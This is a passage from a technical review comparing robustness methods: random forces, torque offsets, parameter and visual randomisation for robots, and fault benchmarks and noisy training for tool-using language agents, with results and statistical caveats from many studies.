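| Random forces | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| Random forces and observation noise | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.14 |

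The policies trained without randomisation had scored 1.0 on all three tasks in simulation, so a perfect simulation score was no evidence that a policy would work on the arm.

Valassakis and colleagues did not train these policies on the real arm, so the exact share of the attainable gain that each method achieved is unknown. But a success rate cannot exceed 100%, so we can calculate a minimum share. Random forces achieved at least 82% of the attainable gain on reaching and 76% on pushing, compared with at least 53% and 18% for randomised parameters.

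The samples are small: each rate for reaching and pushing comes from 21 trials, seven for each of three goals, and each rate for sliding comes from seven, so the 0.14 is a single success. If random forces and randomised parameters produced equally good policies, a gap as large as the one on reaching would appear about 16% of the time, and a gap as large as the one on pushing would appear less than 1% of the time. These calculations ignore variation between training runs, because repeated trials of one policy don't measure how well another policy trained in the same way would do.

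Some of the difference on pushing arose before the policies reached the real arm. The policy trained with randomised parameters succeeded in only 55% of trials in its own simulator, while the one trained with random forces always succeeded in its own. A policy without memory can't tell whether the block is heavy or light, so it must use movements that suit both. More tuning might have helped. Valassakis and colleagues conclude only that random forces are at least as good as randomised parameters when engineers have limited time to tune each task, and they found no clear winner across all their measures.

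Adding noise and delays to the sensor readings lowered success on every task, although real sensors have both. The researchers suspect that the ranges of noise and delay needed more tuning. On the sliding task, the extra noise seems to have made the policy too cautious. The object fell off in one of seven trials instead of four, but it never reached the target.

Policies with memory mostly did worse, although memory could have let them adapt to the real arm. On the reaching task, their success rate was 0.10 with random forces and 0.14 with randomised parameters. The episodes may have been too short for the policies to infer how the arm was behaving.

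An earlier test on the same model of arm found a smaller benefit. In *Modelling Generalized Forces with Reinforcement Learning for Sim-to-Real Transfer* (2019), Jeong, Kay and colleagues tested each policy 50 times at moving an object to a target. With the same training schedule, the policy trained without random forces succeeded in 62% of trials and the policy trained with them in 70%, a difference of four trials. Replacing the random forces with forces learned from a few minutes of real movement raised success to 84%.

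If the simulator is good enough, a policy may not need randomisation. *Crossing the Gap* groups *Sim2Real Transfer for Reinforcement Learning without Dynamics Randomization* (2020) with studies that carefully measure the real system and build those measurements into the simulator. In the 2020 study, a policy trained without randomisation learned an insertion task more reliably than one trained with it, and performed as well or better on the real robot.

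### Lasting changes in a walking robot

Valassakis and colleagues did not deliberately change the arm after training in any of their tests. Campanaro, Gangapurwala and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Deploying Robust Locomotion Policies with Minimal Dynamics Randomization*, made such changes to four-legged robots, which, unlike the arm, can fall over.

The researchers first applied random forces to the body of ANYmal C, the larger of their two robots. With forces above 5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water, and torques above 3 newton-metres, the simulated robot learned to pronk, which means bouncing on all four legs at once. Pronking helped it withstand pushes but wasted energy and was unsuitable for the real robot. They therefore applied random torques only to the joints.

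The policy chooses a target angle q* for each joint, and a simple controller converts it into a torque:

τ = K_p(q* − q) − K_d q̇ + τ_random

The first term pulls the joint towards its target, and the second damps the movement. In plain random force injection, τ_random changes every time the controller updates. Campanaro and colleagues also tried a torque offset that they drew at the start of each episode and held constant.

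Fresh noise makes a joint reach its target a little sooner or later, much as friction or a delay would, while a constant offset changes where the joint comes to rest. If nothing else is pulling on the joint, it stops where the offset balances the first term, offset/K_p away from the target. ANYmal's K_p was 80, so an offset of 20 Nm moves the resting position by 0.25 radians, or about 14 degrees. A payload has a similar effect because its weight makes the joints sag, and the policy has to learn to aim beyond the intended angle.

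To compare the methods, the researchers had ANYmal climb 50 random sets of stairs in a different simulator from the one used for training. The robot succeeded if it moved forward at least 2.5 metres in eight seconds without falling. They changed one condition at a time, including pushes, slippery ground and body mass. The mass ranged from 22 to 65 kg, compared with 27 kg in training with random torques.

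| Random torque in training | Average success with changed mass, relative to fresh noise |
|---|---|
| Fresh noise at every update | – |
| Fresh noise and a constant offset, added together | 41% better |
| Constant offset only | about 53% better |
| Fresh noise in half of the simulated copies, a constant offset in the other half | about 53% better |

Plain random forces did worst. The difference grew when the researchers mounted a robot arm on ANYmal's back, which none of the policies had trained with. Plain random forces then lost about half of their success rate even at the body mass used in training, and the constant offset and the half-and-half mixture did about 62% better. (On their website, Campanaro and colleagues give 62.5% instead of 53% for the mixture's advantage without the arm, so the exact size is uncertain.)

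A policy trained with the mixture of fresh noise and a constant offset performed nearly as well as one trained with extensive parameter randomisation and a learned motor model, and sometimes better. The test simulator also used a learned motor model, which probably favoured the second policy. But the constant offset alone did about as well as the mixture in tests with changed mass, so the fresh noise seems to have contributed little there.

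These comparisons took place in simulation. Of the policies trained with random torques, only those trained with the mixture ran on real robots. The real ANYmal walked with the extra arm, and the smaller Unitree A1 carried loads of up to about 5 kg. An A1 policy trained without randomisation failed to transfer to the real robot.

### Why fresh noise is a poor imitation of a payload

Suppose each random torque is equally likely to take any value between −40 and 40 Nm, the widest range that Campanaro and colleagues tried. Its standard deviation is σ = 40/√3, or about 23 Nm. The average of n independent torques has a standard deviation of

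σ/√n

When the torque is drawn independently at each step, its average over 100 steps has a standard deviation of only about 2.3 Nm. A constant offset drawn from the same range never averages out, so its standard deviation is still 23 Nm. If the simulator holds each torque for m steps before drawing another, 100 steps contain only 100/m independent draws, and the standard deviation of the average lies between these two values.

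| How long each torque lasts | Standard deviation of the average over 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 1 step | 2.3 Nm |
| 10 steps | 7.3 Nm |
| 50 steps | 16.3 Nm |
| Whole episode | 23.1 Nm |

The A1's simulated controller updates 500 times a second, so 100 steps take a fifth of a second. Over a full second, the standard deviation for fresh noise falls to about 1 Nm.

A payload might add 10 Nm to the load on one knee. With a constant offset, 37.5% of training episodes have at least that much extra torque in the same direction. With fresh noise, the average torque reaches that level in fewer than one in 100,000 stretches of 100 steps, so the policy gets almost no training in carrying a load. Independent pixel noise does not imitate a uniformly brighter photograph for the same reason. Stronger noise is impractical because matching the constant offset over 100 steps would require torques of up to 400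 Nm in either direction.

Some engineers choose forces that last for an intermediate time. In *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018), random forces on an object in a robot hand fade by 1% every 80 milliseconds, so each takes about 5.5 seconds to lose half its strength. *Mana* (2026), which trains robots to handle jointed tools, keeps each force for several steps. *DeXtreme* (2022) combines lasting and fresh noise in its commands and sensor readings:

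f(x) = x + δ + ε

where δ stays the same for an episode and ε changes at every step.

Even a constant offset only roughly imitates a payload, because the torque from a real load changes as the leg bends and as the foot leaves the ground. In *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection*, Cha, Cha and colleagues (2026) show mathematically that changed physical parameters in general act like joint torques that depend on the robot's state.

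### What a controller can learn from noise

In a simple model from control theory, fresh random forces teach the controller nothing at all about lasting errors. Let x be a robot's distance from its target, and let the controller respond with a command u = −kx. At each step,

x_next = ax + bu + w

where a and b describe the robot and w is fresh noise with variance σ². Charge the controller x² + ru² per step, so that it has to balance accuracy against effort. If the controller keeps the robot stable, its long-run average cost is

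σ²(1 + rk²) / (1 − (a − bk)²)

The noise strength σ² multiplies the whole cost, so the best k is the same at every noise level. This also holds in the standard version with many variables. Gravell and Summers (2020), in *Robust Learning-Based Control via Bootstrapped Multiplicative Noise*, contrast this with noise in the system's parameters, which changes the best controller.

Gravell, Mohajerin Esfahani and Summers (2019), in *Learning Robust Controllers for Linear Quadratic Systems with Multiplicative Noise*, give a one-variable example. Let a now describe the robot and its controller together, and add fresh noise δ with variance α to it:

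x_next = (a + δ)x

The average of x² is multiplied by a² + α at each step, so it shrinks to zero only if a² + α is less than 1. In that case, the system without noise also remains stable under any constant error in a of up to √(a² + α) − |a|. With a = 0.8 and α = 0.2, that margin is about 0.12. Noise that changes at every step can therefore protect against a lasting error if the noise alters how the robot responds, rather than only pushing the robot.

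Fresh forces can still help a neural network, because its policy is nonlinear and it learns only from situations that come up in training. Without them, a simulated arm follows nearly the same paths each time, and the policy may behave badly as soon as the real arm strays from those paths. Valassakis and colleagues suggest that random forces work by making the training situations more varied. That would fit the arm results, where the robot mainly had to recover from small departures from its usual path.

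Dealing with a constant load often requires memory as well. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a robot driving up a slope. If its controller applies force only in proportion to the current speed error, it applies no force when the error is zero, so the robot settles at a speed below the one requested. Integral action, which adds up the error over time, provides the missing force. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (2022) gives a learned controller such a running total as a form of memory. Campanaro and colleagues' policies also received a history of recent joint errors and velocities, which could help them detect a constant offset and correct for it.

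However, memory learned in simulation may not transfer. In *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs* (2021), a learned controller for a small aircraft corrected lasting errors in the simulator but left a steady error in real flight. The researchers tried several remedies, including training with disturbances to the controller's input. Some reduced the error, but none removed it. The error disappeared when they estimated it in flight and added that amount to the target.

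### Random forces on humanoid robots

Zhang and colleagues found that a humanoid's heavy upper body makes its leg motors respond late, and that Campanaro and colleagues' mixture doesn't account for this delay. Zhang's team added a random delay in training and limited the random torques to 10% of each motor's maximum. With the resulting policy, a real robot 1.65 metres tall walked and withstood pushes.

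In simulation, they then changed the robot's mass, its motor settings and the forces on it to compare this simple method with randomising a fuller set of parameters. The simple method worked mainly for moderate changes, while the fuller set also worked for larger ones. Stronger random torques would have increased robustness, but would also have produced jerkier commands that real motors struggle to follow.

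Other humanoid projects combine both methods. *Learning Human-to-Humanoid Real-Time Whole-Body Teleoperation* (2024) adds torque noise of up to 10% of each joint's limit and randomises friction, masses, motor settings, delays and terrain. *CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling humanoids remotely, includes random forces among its randomised parameters.

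## What does randomising a fixed list of physical parameters miss?

Randomising physical parameters prepares a robot only for conditions that some setting of those parameters can roughly reproduce. If the list omits springy joints or soft ground, varying masses and frictions can't fully compensate, and very wide ranges can make the robot too cautious to do its job. In one study of a humanoid, disturbances from small random neural networks prepared the robot better than parameter randomisation did for problems not on the list, although the study trained only a few policies with each method.

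### How rescaled physics works

Domain randomisation usually starts from the best available model of the robot and multiplies its parameters by random factors. Peng and colleagues multiplied the mass of each arm segment by a factor between 0.25 and 4, the damping of each joint by 0.2 to 20, and the controller's gains, which set how strongly the motors respond to an error, by 0.5 to 2. They also randomised the puck's friction, the table's height, sensor noise, the time between commands and other properties, for a total of 95 random values. They drew the mass factors on a logarithmic scale, so a segment was as likely to become lighter as heavier. Drawing the factors evenly between 0.25 and 4 would have made a segment lighter only 20% of the time.

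Let μ stand for one complete list of parameter values and ρ for the distribution it comes from. Training looks for the policy π with the highest value of

J(π) = E[ E[ Σ r(s_t, a_t) ] ], with μ drawn from ρ in the outer average

Here r is the reward for taking action a_t in state s_t, and the inner average runs over attempts at the task with physics μ. Most of the values in μ stay the same throughout an attempt, so the policy has to cope with lasting changes. But J averages over all the simulated robots, so a policy can score well while failing on an unusual combination of parameters.

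Leaving a single item off the list can sharply reduce success. Peng and colleagues' full method succeeded in 89% of trials on the real arm. Success fell to 64% when they stopped randomising the arm's masses, 48% without random friction, 29% with a fixed time between commands and 25% without sensor noise. Each figure comes from only 12 to 28 trials, but the largest drops are unlikely to be due to chance. In Valassakis and colleagues' tests, however, adding sensor noise and delays lowered success, so the right list evidently depends on the robot and the task.

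A policy can sometimes handle a change that the list only partly covers. Peng and colleagues stuck a packet of crisps to the bottom of the puck, which lowered its friction and changed its contact with the table in ways the simulator did not model. The arm still succeeded in 91% of trials.

### Ranges that are too narrow or too wide

The method relies on the real robot resembling one of the simulated ones. According to *Sim-to-Real Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion* (2025), parameter ranges that are too narrow may not include the real robot, while ranges that are too wide can produce overly cautious or unstable policies, or make the task too hard to learn.

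Both problems appear in tests of a two-legged robot. In *Beyond Domain Randomization*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested a 19 kg robot with a 15 kg payload and, separately, on slippery ground. The narrow training ranges, with payloads up to 3 kg and friction coefficients down to 0.4, covered neither test condition. The wide ranges, which extended to 20 kg and 0.05, covered both. The table gives success rates in a simulator not used for training.

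| Training | Heavy payload | Slippery ground |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow ranges | 3% | 54% |
| Wide ranges | 0% | 0% |
| Wide ranges, with a network that infers the current conditions | 70% | 95% |
| Adapted to data from the test condition | 97% | 99% |

With the policy trained on wide ranges, the robot walked on its knees in a deep crouch. This kept it stable with any load, but Dai and colleagues counted it as a failure because they wanted upright walking. The wide ranges became useful once a network inferred the current conditions from the robot's recent movements, because the policy no longer had to use the same gait for every load. This combination achieved 71% of the attainable gain with the payload and 91% on slippery ground, taking the narrow ranges as the baseline and the adapted policy as the targeted one.

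Cha and colleagues compared three sets of randomisation ranges on a simulated humanoid under normal conditions. The typical error in forward speed was 0.35 m/s with narrow ranges, 0.20 m/s with medium ones and 0.27 m/s with wide ones. The medium ranges did best, but an engineer cannot tell from a test under normal conditions which ranges will work best on unfamiliar ground.

### A robot that transferred without randomisation

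In *Dynamics Randomization Revisited*, Xie, Da and colleagues (2020) trained policies for the four-legged Laikago robot without randomising its physics. The real robot walked, trotted and paced with these policies straight away, although an earlier project had failed at direct transfer with the same robot model and similar movements.

These policies already tolerated large errors. The trotting robot stayed upright with an average of 9 kg of extra mass in simulation and 10 kg in reality. In both settings, it tolerated control delays of about 16 or 17 milliseconds. The pacing robot carried an extra 20 kg in simulation but only 8 kg in reality. The robot passed each test if it kept its balance for ten seconds, even if it didn't walk at the requested speed. Xie and colleagues tried only one policy per gait on the real robot.

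They then changed two design choices to find out why the earlier project had failed. First, they stopped giving the policy an estimate of the body's velocity. The pacing robot could no longer control its sideways movement and often fell. Randomising mass, inertia, motor gain and delay during training did not make up for the missing estimate, and neither did adding sideways pushes.

Second, they made the joints stiffer by raising the gain from 40 to 160. A joint that is 0.1 radians from its target then gets a torque of 16 Nm instead of 4 Nm, before damping. The motors therefore react much more forcefully if a foot touches the ground earlier or later than expected. The trotting policies with stiffer joints sometimes kicked backwards before a foot had landed, and they failed on the real robot with or without randomisation.

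Randomisation also reduced some aspects of performance. It raised the delay that the stiff trotting policies could tolerate from 17 to 41 milliseconds, but the real delay was under 4 milliseconds. The sideways push they could withstand fell from 18 to 12 newtons, though the results varied a lot between training runs. With the original, softer joints, randomisation lowered the robot's top trotting speed from 1.1 to 0.9 m/s.

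Xie and colleagues recommend randomising only the parameters that the simulator gets badly wrong. When they randomised delay alone, up to 20 milliseconds, the robot could tolerate a delay of 32 milliseconds in simulation and in reality. This advice works if engineers can identify the important errors in advance, but it is less useful when the simulator has no parameter for the effect that causes the problem.

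### Every parameter change acts as an extra torque

Cha and colleagues use the robot's equation of motion to show what parameter randomisation can and cannot cover. In the original simulator,

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_command

This is the equation used earlier for random forces, but it writes velocity as q̇ and acceleration as q̈, and has separate terms for gravity (G) and ground contact (τ_contact). C now covers only velocity-dependent forces, and τ_command is the policy's commanded torque.

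Randomising the parameters changes each term by some amount, written here with a Δ. The motors may also deliver a torque that differs from the command by Δτ_motor. Moving all these changes to the right-hand side leaves the original robot with one additional torque:

M(q)q̈ + C(q, q̇) + G(q) + τ_contact = τ_command + τ_extra

τ_extra = Δτ_motor − ΔM q̈ − ΔC − ΔG − Δτ_contact

(The printed formula also has a minus sign before the motor term, which looks like a slip and does not affect the argument.)

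The extra torque depends on the robot's *state*, which includes its positions, velocities and contacts with the ground. In the earlier example of a joint with increased inertia, this torque is −0.5q̈, so it changes sign whenever the acceleration does.

Each setting of the parameters gives one function from states to extra torques. Parameter randomisation covers the real robot only if the difference between the robot and the simulator is one of these functions. Widening the parameter ranges allows larger extra torques but does not add new kinds of function.

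Randomising a joint's inertia and damping cannot reproduce the effect of a spring. If the joint turns about a vertical axis, gravity has no effect on it. Extra inertia adds a torque proportional to acceleration, and extra damping adds one proportional to velocity, so both are zero when the joint is still. A spring adds a torque of −k(q − q₀), which pulls the joint towards its resting position q₀ even when it isn't moving. With a stiffness k of 250 Nm per radian, this torque is 25 Nm when the joint is 0.1 radians from q₀.

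Real motors and gears have many effects that a fixed list of parameters can miss, including friction that varies with speed in complicated ways and small uneven pulls that depend on the motor's angle. Some simulators leave these effects out. Others model an effect, such as the softness of the ground, but do not let engineers change it during training.

### Random networks as disturbances

Instead of trying to list every effect, Cha and colleagues generate the extra torque with a small neural network whose weights are random:

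τ = τ_command + σ tanh(N_φ(s))

N_φ is the network, φ its weights and s the robot's state. The tanh function keeps every output between −1 and 1, and σ sets the maximum size, which was 50 Nm for the joints. The same network also pushes on the robot's body with forces of up to 80 newtons. Training goes as follows:

1. At the start of each attempt, draw all the network's weights at random from a Gaussian distribution.
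2. At each time step, feed the network the state of the simulated robot, with each value scaled to a typical size.
3. Add the network's torques to those that the policy requests.
4. Keep the weights fixed until the attempt ends, then draw new ones.

Half of the simulated robots get no extra torque, so the policy also learns to walk normally. The network itself is never trained and needs no data from the real robot.

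The network's weights stay fixed during an attempt, so the same state always produces the same torque. The disturbance persists like a constant torque offset, but it also varies as the robot moves. The network has no constant terms, so an all-zero input produces no torque. Cha and colleagues chose this design because they expect the simulator to be most accurate when the robot is motionless in its default pose, with its motors off and nothing touching it.

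They argue that networks can represent a wider range of functions than the simulator's parameters can. This alone does not show that the method will work, because a network with random weights will almost never behave like a particular spring or floor. The policy has to learn something general from thousands of disturbances that are all inaccurate in detail, and only an experiment can show whether it does.

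### A comparison on a humanoid

Cha and colleagues trained policies in three ways for TOCABI, a humanoid robot that is 1.8 metres tall and weighs about 100 kg. The first randomised a list of physical parameters, including masses, friction, damping, motor strength and sensor noise. The second used random forces and varied motor strength by up to 20%. The third used random networks. All three also included random delays of up to 10 milliseconds.

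The first three rows of the table give the average walking speed in simulation at a commanded speed of 0.8 m/s. The last two give the share of 2,048 simulated robots that succeeded over 20 seconds at a commanded speed of 0.4 m/s.

| Test | Random parameters | Random forces and motor strength | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions | 0.42 m/s | 0.72 m/s | 0.83 m/s |
| Highest joint damping and friction | 0.17 m/s | 0.63 m/s | 0.72 m/s |
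| Springy joints | 0.00 m/s | 0.06 m/s | 0.36 m/s |
| Parameters within the training ranges | 94.1% | 82.3% | 99.7% |
| Ranges widened by 10%, with varied friction | 89.5% | 77.9% | 98.4% |

The springy joints had a stiffness of 250 Nm per radian, as in the example above. Once a joint moves more than 0.2 radians from its resting position, the spring's torque exceeds 50 Nm, the most the random networks could produce. So no network in training could have fully reproduced the spring's effect, yet the policies still walked at almost half the requested speed.

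Parameter randomisation reached only about half the requested speed even under normal conditions, so springy joints may not be the only cause of its failure with them. That low speed is hard to reconcile with the typical error of 0.20 m/s that the same paper gives for this method at the same maximum command.

The fourth row is surprising because the policies trained with random networks did better even on the ranges that the parameter-randomised policies had trained on. With the wider ranges, failures rose from 120 to 216 robots for parameter randomisation and from 6 to 33 for random networks. It is unclear how unfamiliar the friction was in this test, because the main text gives a range of 0.7 to 1.3 times normal, which is inside the training range, while an appendix gives coefficients from 0.4 to 1.85.

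Another simulated test, lasting one minute, combined soft ground, rough terrain and altered feet. Each method had three policies, trained from different random seeds. All three policies trained with randomised physical parameters fell within 6 seconds. Two of the three trained with random forces also fell, but none of those trained with random networks did.

On the real robot, all three methods worked about equally well on an ordinary laboratory floor. Cha and colleagues then had the robot walk across a gym mat 6 cm thick. With parameter randomisation, it fell on every seed. With random forces, some seeds succeeded, while others failed or veered badly off course. With random networks, it crossed the mat on every seed.

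These results favour the random networks, but they come from only three seeds per method, and Cha and colleagues were testing their own method. If three of six equally good policies fall, all three will come from the same method 10% of the time by chance. The robot also had heavier feet and extra batteries during the mat test, so the mat may not have caused all the falls.

The competing methods might have done better with other settings. Cha and colleagues chose the parameter ranges partly for accurate walking under normal conditions, and they don't report testing the wider ranges on the mat. They also randomised motor strength instead of using the constant torque offset that had helped most in Campanaro and colleagues' tests when mass changed.

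The random networks contain no information about springs, mats or heavier feet. Cha and colleagues supplied only the general assumption that a simulator's errors act like joint torques that depend on the robot's state. A perturbation can therefore prepare a robot for a shift without containing any information about that particular shift, if it has a structure that many possible shifts share. Each item in a list of named parameters is more realistic, but the list leaves out anything its author did not think of or could not simulate.

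### Randomising what a robot sees

No torque applied to a robot's joints can reproduce the effect of moving its camera. Engineers prepare robots that act on camera images by randomising the images, usually by varying another fixed list of properties that includes lighting, textures, clutter and camera position.

Randomising the listed parameters can help a great deal. *VLK* (2026) tests a simulated humanoid's walking under varied lighting and camera conditions. The humanoid succeeded 41% of the time when trained without visual randomisation, 48% with random cameras, 87% with random lighting and 90% with both. If training on both counts as targeted, random lighting alone achieved 94% of the attainable gain and random cameras alone achieved 14%.

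In *RoboTwin 2.0*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomised clutter, backgrounds, lighting, table height and the wording of instructions for two-armed robots. They took two existing models and trained one version of each on clean simulations of 32 tasks and another on randomised simulations. They then trained both versions on the same clean demonstrations of new tasks. In randomised test scenes, the versions trained on randomised simulations had higher success rates, by 10.2 percentage points for one model and 4.2 for the other.

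On a real robot, adding 1,000 randomised simulated demonstrations to ten real ones raised success from 9% to 42% on cluttered tables with unfamiliar backgrounds. Chen and colleagues did not try adding 1,000 clean simulated demonstrations, so part of this gain may come from the extra data. They also moved the simulated camera by no more than 1 cm, which prepares a robot for a slightly misaligned camera but probably not for a new viewpoint.

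*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broader test of models that turn images and written instructions into robot actions, using 10,030 variations of simulated tasks. Its automatic pipeline also generated more than 20,000 varied training demonstrations. The table shows one model's success rates before and after training on them.

| Change at test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
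| Camera position | 55.6% | 92.8% |
| Image noise | 78.6% | 89.3% |
| Object layout | 68.7% | 77.6% |
| Reworded instructions | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| Lighting | 92.7% | 94.9% |
| Robot's starting pose | 21.7% | 30.3% |

The extra training nearly solved the problem of moved cameras but helped little with unfamiliar starting poses. A better model can help more with starting poses. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer model succeeded on 60.8% of the starting-pose tests without any extra training on perturbed tasks. It succeeded on only 65.7% of the moved-camera tests, far fewer than the model trained on varied scenes.

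Changing only the appearance of a scene can also help with moved cameras. *ReShoot* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) used a video generator to redraw recorded demonstrations with new colours, materials and backgrounds, keeping the outlines and the robot's actions the same. Replacing half of the training examples with redrawn ones raised success on a sample of the *LIBERO-Plus* tests by 22.5 points under changed camera positions and 12.1 points under image noise, though the redrawing deliberately included neither change. Success did not improve under changed lighting. Kim and colleagues suggest that training on the same movement in many appearances makes a policy rely less on surface details and more on the scene's structure.

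Kim and colleagues trained a real robot arm using only black objects. Redrawing the demonstrations in other colours raised its success on recoloured objects from 0 to 19 out of 40 trials. The redrawn videos included the test colours, so this was close to targeted training. They did not compare it with simple random colour changes, which would take much less computation.

A policy's design can prevent it from benefiting from widely varied training cameras. In *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies*, Nakura, Krishna and colleagues (2026) trained several policies with the same kind of randomised cameras. When the task was to pick up and place a can, a popular design succeeded 1.3% of the time and their own design 96.7%. Their policy keeps information from every part of the image and labels each part with its position relative to the robot. Labelling by position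 in the picture instead lowered success to 68.7%. As with Laikago's missing velocity estimate, varied training could not make up for information that the policy lacked.

Their design needs depth measurements and the exact position of each camera, and its performance still depends on the range of camera angles it was trained on. On a cabinet-opening task, it opened the door 64% as far as the demonstrations did when the cameras were within that range, and 51% as far when they were at unfamiliar angles.

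Instructions pose a different problem, because a robot should ignore a change in wording but respond to a change in meaning. Fei and colleagues found that one model performed almost as well on a group of tasks when they left the instruction blank. When they asked for tomato sauce instead of the usual alphabet soup, success fell almost to zero, and the model tended to carry out the original task. Its good scores on reworded instructions are therefore partly due to its insensitivity to what the instructions mean, and training on more rewordings of the same request would not correct that insensitivity.

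Kim and colleagues redrew demonstrations of a robot picking up a red cube so that the cube was blue, and changed the instruction to match. They then put a red and a blue cube on the table and asked the real robot for the blue one. It delivered the blue cube in 9 of 21 trials, compared with none for a policy trained only on the original recordings.

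## Which disturbances should a tool-using language agent be trained on?

Tool-using language agents need training on misleading tool descriptions and failed tool calls more than on typos, which do them fairly little harm. They also need plenty of practice without disturbances, because in one study adding noise to every training episode worked worse than adding none. Training on altered text and tools helped one small model recover from errors it had never trained on, apparently by making it retry more often. Retrying helps with only some failures.

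### How a tool call can go wrong

A tool-using agent is a language model that can run other programs, such as a search engine or a booking system. Suppose a user asks for the capital of Brazil, and the agent has three tools: country_info.capital, country_info.largest_city and country_info.population. Each tool has a name, a description and a list of parameters. The agent writes the call country_info.capital(country="Brazil"), other software runs it, and the result is added to the text the agent reads before its next step.

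The example comes from *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which sorts possible faults by where they enter this process and tests 21 models. The table gives the average loss of accuracy for each group of faults, calculated from the paper's results.

| Where the fault enters | Example | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| The text the agent reads | The user's request contains typos | 3 points |
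| The tools on offer | A second tool has the same name but the wrong parameters | 15 points |
| The descriptions used to choose a tool | A tool with "Budget" in its name has a higher price in its description | 41 points |
| The results of execution | The tool times out | 29 points |

The benchmark alters 199 tasks from five older test sets in 22 ways, giving 3,522 altered tasks. Zhou and colleagues matched each kind of alteration to a problem that software developers had reported or researchers had documented. In one report, an agent copied a user's typo into the name of a tool and crashed the software that runs the tools. In another, two servers offered tools with the same name and the agent software froze. The evidence is less direct for four of the 22 kinds of alteration.

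### What a typo test would miss

No model lost more than 5 points on average across four kinds of altered text. Typos alone lowered scores by 3 to 13 points, while rewording the request, the tool descriptions or the parameter descriptions usually had very little effect. The average therefore understates the effect of typos.

The other faults were still far more damaging. The table shows accuracy on some of the individual tests for two open Qwen3 models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, and for o4-mini, a reasoning model OpenAI released in 2025.

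| Test | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered task | 67.3% | 74.9% | 70.9% |
| Typos in the request | 58.8% | 64.3% | 61.8% |
| Second tool with the same name | 47.4% | 58.6% | 51.9% |
| Misleading "Budget" name | 32.4% | 33.3% | 60.8% |
| Timeout | 66.8% | 72.9% | 62.3% |
| Too many requests | 21.6% | 49.2% | 7.0% |
| Invalid credentials | 3.5% | 13.1% | 9.5% |

Qwen3-8B kept 87% of its accuracy when tested on typos, but it failed more than 96% of tasks when the first tool call returned an error about invalid credentials. Timeouts made almost no difference to it, so a developer who tested only typos and timeouts would have missed this weakness and might have considered the model ready for use. These scores don't support Zhou and colleagues' description of the differences between types of execution error as small compared with the differences between models. *ReliabilityBench*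 (2026) rightly measures rewording and infrastructure faults separately, pointing out that an agent can cope well with one and badly with the other.

The 41-point loss from misleading descriptions is partly due to how the tests are scored. Two of the six tests add a copy of the right tool under a shortened name, such as cou_info.cap, and accept only the copy as correct. In the published example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil, which seems to give the model no reason to avoid country_info.capital. On average, the models lost 55 points on these two tests and 31 on the other four. o4-mini lost 60 points on the two and 13 on the other four. Misleading descriptions are therefore still a serious problem for most of these models, but perhaps a modest one for o4-mini.

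With 199 tasks, the margins of error are also wide, at about 6 or 7 points either way for each model's accuracy on unaltered tasks and about 7 for its loss from each group of faults. One of the five source test sets was unsuitable for the tests with extra tools and misleading descriptions, so those losses come from comparing slightly different sets of tasks. The margins are too wide to rank similar models, but they can't explain a gap between 3 points and 29.

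Most of the models are small by current standards, with at most 32 billion parameters. Within that range, size alone did not help much. Execution errors lowered the score of LoopTool, a model trained to use tools, by 30 points in the 8-billion-parameter version and 40 points in the 32-billion-parameter one.

### Longer tasks and newer models

Each of these tasks needs only one correct call. In a longer conversation, an agent could ask the user for clarification, but an early mistake could also spoil everything that follows. *AgentNoiseBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, including some newer and larger ones, on longer tasks. A language model rewrote users' instructions and tool results, using a prompt optimised to make OpenAI's o3 fail as often as possible while keeping the tasks solvable. The noise was therefore closer to a worst case than to a random sample of everyday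 faults.

On customer-service tasks, GPT-5.2 succeeded 81% of the time without noise, 72% with noise from the user and 61% with noise from the tools. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning succeeded 73%, 65% and 57% of the time. On a second set of tasks, such as ordering food and booking travel, each kind of noise lowered GPT-5.2's success rate from 53% to 45%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, but these results suggest that tool faults were a problem for larger models as well as small ones.

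The user noise in this benchmark consists of vague, contradictory or irrelevant instructions rather than typos, and contradictions did the most harm. Outright failures were the most harmful tool faults. Most models did worst when the noise came in the middle of a task. Zhou and colleagues always put the error at the first call, so they may have underestimated the harm the same errors do later.

### Learning to try again

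Zhou and colleagues also tested whether training could reduce these losses. They borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, but varied text and tools instead of masses and friction. They started from ToolRL, an existing recipe that trains a model by reinforcement learning on about 4,000 tool-use examples. The model earns up to 1 point for a call in the right format and up to 3 for the right tool and parameters.

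The first version of the training set contained only altered examples, drawn evenly from the 16 alterations that change text, tools or descriptions. A second version kept about half of the examples clean. Neither version included execution errors, because those arise only when a tool runs and the examples were fixed in advance. The table compares four copies of the same 3-billion-parameter model.

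| Training | Unaltered | Altered text | Extra tools | Misleading descriptions | Execution errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tool training | 60.8% | 59.4% | 41.3% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| Clean examples | 63.8% | 61.8% | 49.5% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| Altered examples | 64.3% | 63.4% | 49.6% | 31.2% | 41.2% |
| Half clean, half altered | 65.8% | 60.9% | 50.6% | 29.5% | 42.6% |

Training on the altered examples reduced the accuracy lost to execution errors from 31.5 points to 23.1, although the model had never trained on such errors. Accuracy rose most on misleading descriptions, which the training included. The training also included extra tools, but accuracy with them hardly changed, so training on a disturbance does not guarantee that a model will learn to handle it.

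To explain the gain on execution errors, the researchers examined the failures. After a timeout, the model trained on clean examples sometimes gave up. When asked for an account balance, for example, it told the user that something had gone wrong and asked for the same access token again. After training on altered examples, failures without a second tool call fell from 380 to 240, while failures with a wrong second call rose from 428 to 462. The model therefore retried more often, and most of the additional retries succeeded. This is consistent with the model having become more persistent, but it does not show how the altered examples made it so.

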